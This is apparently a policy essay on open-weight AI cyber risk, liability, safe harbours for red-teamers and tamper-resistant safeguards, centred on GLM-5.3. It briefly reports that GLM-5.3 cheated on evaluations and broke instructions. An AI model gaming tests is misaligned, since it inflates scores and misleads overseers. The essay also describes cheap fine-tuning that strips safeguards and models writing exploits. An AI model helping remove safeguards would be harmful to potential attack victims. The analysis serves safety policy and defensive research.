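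AISI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it trailed closed models by almost seven months. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was comparable in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits (working attacks on a security flaw).

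The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these scores don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Wei and colleagues described this problem.

Measuring the gap in months also leaves out cost. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus. Under the fixed budget that Wei and colleagues recommend, a cheap model could be more dangerous than its ranking suggests if repeated attempts help.

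AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. It had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, and planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay an open release.

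In Anthropic's analysis, published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own, and that its lax safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors. Vonk (2026) gives the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit known bugs in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

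Companies on both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is cautious about open ones. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wants the United States to produce more open models. Newsroom America's report on the dispute (2026) also cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. That argument could hold even if Anthropic's measurements are right.

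Some of the reassuring evidence was soon out of date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because in July Kimi K3 had failed to achieve the most severe outcome on any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, had averaged 20. That gap was real, but it was between different models, and Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 came out two months later. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the outside testing company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but also break instructions in separate evaluations. Cheating on tests can lead to scores that overstate a model's skill.

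The most direct reply came from Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI. Lambert had argued that even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger. He saw the release of GLM-5.3 as a test of this view, and after more than a month he saw little public evidence of serious harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by the argument but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get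 people to visit the page.

No source records Henderson's view of the AISI estimate or of GLM-5.3, but parts of the 2024 assessment need revising under the framework he signed. In the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues relied on there being no known case of attackers using an open model to automate vulnerability detection. Researchers have now shown that an open model can find flaws and turn them into working attacks. This is strong evidence of capability, though it doesn't establish how much criminals have used the model. The comparison with closed models has also changed, because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and Z.ai let anyone download a model with similar abilities.

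The assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools has held so far, but it now depends on a lead of a few months. Defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 appeared. Each flaw they fixed before then was one fewer for an attacker with GLM-5.3 to use, so the same weights would have added more risk in April than they did in August. Finding a vulnerability gives no such protection until someone repairs it, and Lambert notes that the people who respond to cyberattacks were already under strain by late October.

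## Where responsibility should sit, and the tools that could make openness safer

In their January 2024 brief, Henderson and colleagues advised policymakers to focus on downstream use, information sharing and risk reduction more than on whether a model is open or closed. They reasoned that customers could fine-tune many closed models too. The brief doesn't name an agency to oversee downstream use or explain what powers it would need.

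A more concrete recommendation is that companies warn customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. A firm that unknowingly weakens those safeguards may be liable for the resulting harm.

Governments should also encourage companies to share their safeguards. Most companies kept them private even when they released the model. With the developer's tools, a customer could restore the safety training after fine-tuning. Warnings and shared tools would help the many customers who weaken a model's safety training by accident, but would not stop someone who does it on purpose.

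The brief also calls for guidelines and a legal safe harbour for safety researchers. Some researchers who broke through models' safeguards published detailed instructions for cyberattacks and links to real malicious websites. Guidelines would help researchers decide what to leave out. The safe harbour would legally protect those who follow agreed rules, so they could do the work without unnecessary legal risk.

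### Protecting the people who test models

Two months later, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) set out how such protection might work. Henderson is the last of the paper's 23 authors. They found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarised existing work. Much of the other evidence comes from informal discussions with colleagues, and the team acknowledges that this evidence leaves out researchers whom the rules had deterred altogether.

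They ask companies for two commitments. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would give up claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised computer access, and under the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could run a transparent appeals process.

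In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users or invading their privacy. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. Longpre and colleagues argue that attackers would gain nothing, because anyone who broke the rules would lose the protection.

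OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after reading an early draft of the paper. But a company cannot waive criminal law, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images, even for testing. The team therefore wants governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbours of their own. The US Department of Justice set an example in 2022 with a policy against charging good-faith security researchers.

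Researchers who download an open-weight model have no account to lose, which is one reason so many of them work on Meta's Llama models. They still face some legal risk because Meta reserved the right to withdraw permission to use these models. Confidential reporting is less useful for open models because, although a company may be able to fix a closed model within ninety days, it cannot fix the copies of an open one that people already have.

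### Who is liable for what a model writes

Henderson had already examined when American law would hold anyone responsible for a model's output in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023). The paper begins with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for content that other people supply. This immunity covers a search engine that displays an extract from a website, but it often would not cover the developer of a language model, because the model writes new text. The courts had not yet settled the question.

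Whether a developer has immunity may depend on how it designs the system. If the system only quotes existing pages, it resembles a search engine, and the developer is more likely to have immunity. If the developer hires people to write training examples that make its model safer, it looks more like the author of the answers, and its case for immunity weakens. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley object that this could discourage companies from making their models safer.

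Section 230 covers providers and users of an "interactive computer service", which may not describe an open-weight model running offline on someone's own computer. A website that runs other companies' models probably has immunity, while the companies that made those models may not.

A developer without immunity is not automatically liable, because courts usually require proof that a speaker knew or intended that their speech would help someone commit a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a 1997 case about a manual for contract killers, an appeals court held that the First Amendment would not protect the publisher if it had meant to help murderers, which the publisher had conceded. AI developers are very unlikely to admit this, and knowing generally that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice is probably not enough to make them liable.

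Intent may be easier to prove against someone who fine-tunes a model to do harm. In one case, a researcher trained a model on hate speech from the forum 4chan and had it post there automatically. The more a third party has altered a model, the stronger the argument for holding that party responsible instead of the original developer. But a victim could still claim that the developer was negligent for not guarding against such changes. Henderson's fine-tuning experiments would support that claim, because they make it hard for a developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen the removal of its safeguards.

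Winning such a case may still be worth little. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley expect plaintiffs to sue companies with assets, which they contrast with "open-source software being passed around by individuals". If someone anonymous altered the model and the developer took reasonable care, the victim may have nobody to sue.

They would also change the test for defamation. Since an AI has no state of mind, they want courts to ask whether its design followed standard practices for reducing false statements, with a safe harbour for companies that comply. A court that extended this test to other harms from open models would have to decide whether releasing weights with removable safeguards can count as standard practice.

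### Why licence terms give developers little control

Some developers try to govern downstream use by attaching conditions to their models. The 2024 brief suggested that companies could use licence agreements to require customers to adopt certain protections. A company that sells a fine-tuning API can enforce such terms by refusing service. Henderson and Lemley (2025) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* why a developer has much less power once the weights are public.

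Software companies usually rely on copyright to enforce their licences. A user who breaks certain licence conditions no longer has permission to copy the software, and the company can sue for infringement. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect model weights, because American law requires a human author and an automated process sets the individual numbers. Weights are also functional, and copyright does not cover a method of operation.

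One objection is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though nobody writes that by hand either. The reply is that object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not. Copyright may well protect the software that runs the model, but users can easily switch to another program.

A developer could instead sue someone for breach of contract, but only if that person had agreed to the contract. Meta and Stability AI require people to accept terms before downloading models from the official pages. But other people regularly upload copies elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and those who download these copies may not have agreed to any terms. Federal copyright law may also override contract claims that are effectively copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley think some narrow terms against harmful use could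 survive, but terms against competition probably would not.

Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules against harmful use. Even so, when a US government agency asked about the risks of open models, Meta pointed to its ban on certain high-risk uses. Henderson and Lemley warn policymakers not to rely on such terms until a court has tested them.

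They see good reasons to leave many of these terms unenforceable. The terms can deter honest research and restrict competition, and enforcing them would give companies something like copyright in material they do not own. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) also proposes voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

Henderson and Lemley concede that developers would have fewer ways to prevent misuse. They want legislatures to decide which uses of AI to restrict. A statute applies to everyone who has a copy of the weights, whether or not they accepted a licence, but it would do little against an attacker whom the authorities cannot identify or reach.

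### When the weights themselves may be secret

Henderson distinguishes open from closed models most clearly in his post with Kylie Zhang on the Atomic Energy Act. Under the Act's "born secret" doctrine, some nuclear weapons information is classified automatically, without the official decision that other information needs. Anyone who shares it intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used to do so, can face fines and prison. The government can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break this rule.

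The government did this in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and government employees and used public information. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before. The court, with some apprehension, issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

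Zhang and Henderson reason that a model could break the law in the same way by combining public facts into a description of a weapon. Its developer might not be able to plead ignorance. In the *Progressive* case, the judge seemed to take the publisher's "reason to believe" as given once the government had shown that the information could do harm. AI companies have also warned publicly that their models may pose nuclear risks. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the *Progressive* ruling does not bind other courts.

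They then distinguish between open and closed models. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only an answer containing the secret would be restricted. Filtering an open-weight model's answers is extremely difficult. If users could retrieve the secret from the model, its weights, or the part of them that holds the secret, might be restricted from the moment the model learned it.

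The durability of safeguards could therefore affect whether a release is legal. Zhang and Henderson allow that a model might not be "born secret" if its developer could prevent it from revealing the information. Training the model to refuse would be weak evidence that the developer could, since Qi and colleagues recovered supposedly blocked knowledge by fine-tuning models on harmless data. Leaving the information out of the training data would be stronger evidence, though a capable model might still work it out from ordinary physics.

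Nobody can recall published weights, so any useful check has to come before release. Zhang and Henderson say the law may already put "a hard stop" to releasing some capable models, because safeguards added after training are so easy to get around.

This is a marked change of emphasis from the 2024 brief, in which Henderson and his co-authors used the weakness of safeguards to argue against singling out open models. The two positions are compatible, because the later argument applies only to models containing information the law forbids anyone to communicate. But the later argument shows that Henderson accepts irreversibility can matter more than the similarity between open weights and fine-tuning APIs.

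Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for nuclear secrets. A few large companies may be able to settle the matter privately with officials, but smaller ones will need a clear process. The tests should cover open models that may contain secrets and AI systems that could reconstruct those secrets by doing research with tools. Zhang and Henderson prefer federal rules partly because the Act may override state laws on the same risks, including parts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill.

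Representatives Celeste Maloy of Utah and Sara Jacobs of California have proposed something similar. Their bill would have the Department of Energy's national laboratories test AI systems for nuclear risks before public deployment, according to KSL NewsRadio. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) presents the Act as a precedent for a broader power to classify AI research.

In a mid-2026 post on Bluesky, Henderson called opaque de facto licensing "a recipe for corruption". He was discussing access to closed models, so the remark does not show what he thinks about licensing open ones, but it is consistent with his and Zhang's preference for a clear process over private conversations.

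Zhang and Henderson's closing doubt about restricting information rests partly on cases that involved no AI. Morland assembled his article without AI, and John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. Phillips concluded that the government should guard plutonium more closely, which would be an example of intervening at a later point. Controlling plutonium works even against someone who already has a design, but a hacker with a working exploit needs no comparable material.

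### The technical agenda

Developers could also make open releases safer in the first place. Casper and colleagues, including Henderson, set out 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas.

The first area is the choice of training data. They judge that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

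O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Other filters may fail in ways that the developer discovers only after a long training run. A model may also infer something dangerous from a combination of harmless documents, and a filter that judges documents one at a time would not catch this.

Tamper-resistant training could add a second layer of protection by making what the model did learn harder to recover. Casper and colleagues include "unlearning" in this category, meaning training a model to lose knowledge it already has. The realistic aim is still only to make an attack take more effort.

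Developers also need to know how much protection their safeguards provide. Tampering evaluations, in which testers alter the model as an attacker would, could give a company or regulator better evidence for deciding whether a model should be released.

A developer can also release a model in stages, offering limited access before publishing the weights. If users find an unexpected danger, the developer can still improve the safeguards or change its release plans. But limited access may not reveal what people could do by altering the weights, so staged release works best alongside tampering evaluations.

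Once the weights are public, developers and researchers can still try to trace where modified copies came from and how people use them, which Casper and colleagues call provenance and forensics. Open models often pass through several developers in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for harm. Better tracing would not disable the copies it found, but it could help a court identify the person who made a model dangerous and give governments evidence about which downstream uses need attention.

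### The same rules for open and closed models

Bryan Choi, a legal scholar, agrees with the 2024 brief that openness should not be the dividing line, but his conclusion is less favorable to developers. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) rejects the assumption that releasing a model as open source brings immunity from liability. Choi traces that assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that excused charities from paying for harm they caused. People who give away a model may be generous and may benefit society, but in Choi's view they still have to take due care.

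Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley favour shifting responsibility towards people who modify a model, though they leave room for negligence claims against its developer. Choi's principle is a useful challenge to a policy that concentrates on downstream use, because it would keep the developer's own conduct in question even when the release is free. But it does not settle what due care requires when every known safeguard can fail. A court might accept careful filtering and testing, or decide that some models are too dangerous to release.

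Anthropic would put more of the burden on developers before release. In July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, it said it had never advocated banning open-weight models. It argued that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because those who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, it called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber and biological risks and for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, could be exempt.

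Anthropic regards open models as potentially riskier because developers cannot easily safeguard, monitor or withdraw them. It wants testing to establish whether each one is. This approach resembles the federal testing that Zhang and Henderson propose for nuclear secrets, but covers many more dangers. It also avoids the main weakness of downstream rules, which may apply only after someone has a dangerous model.

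Lawmakers would still have to decide what happens to a model that fails testing, which Anthropic's statement leaves open. If regulators tested an open model only as released, they could approve one that an attacker could make dangerous for a few dollars. They would also need other countries to cooperate, since a model blocked in one country could reach its citizens from another. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might agree because it too has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons.
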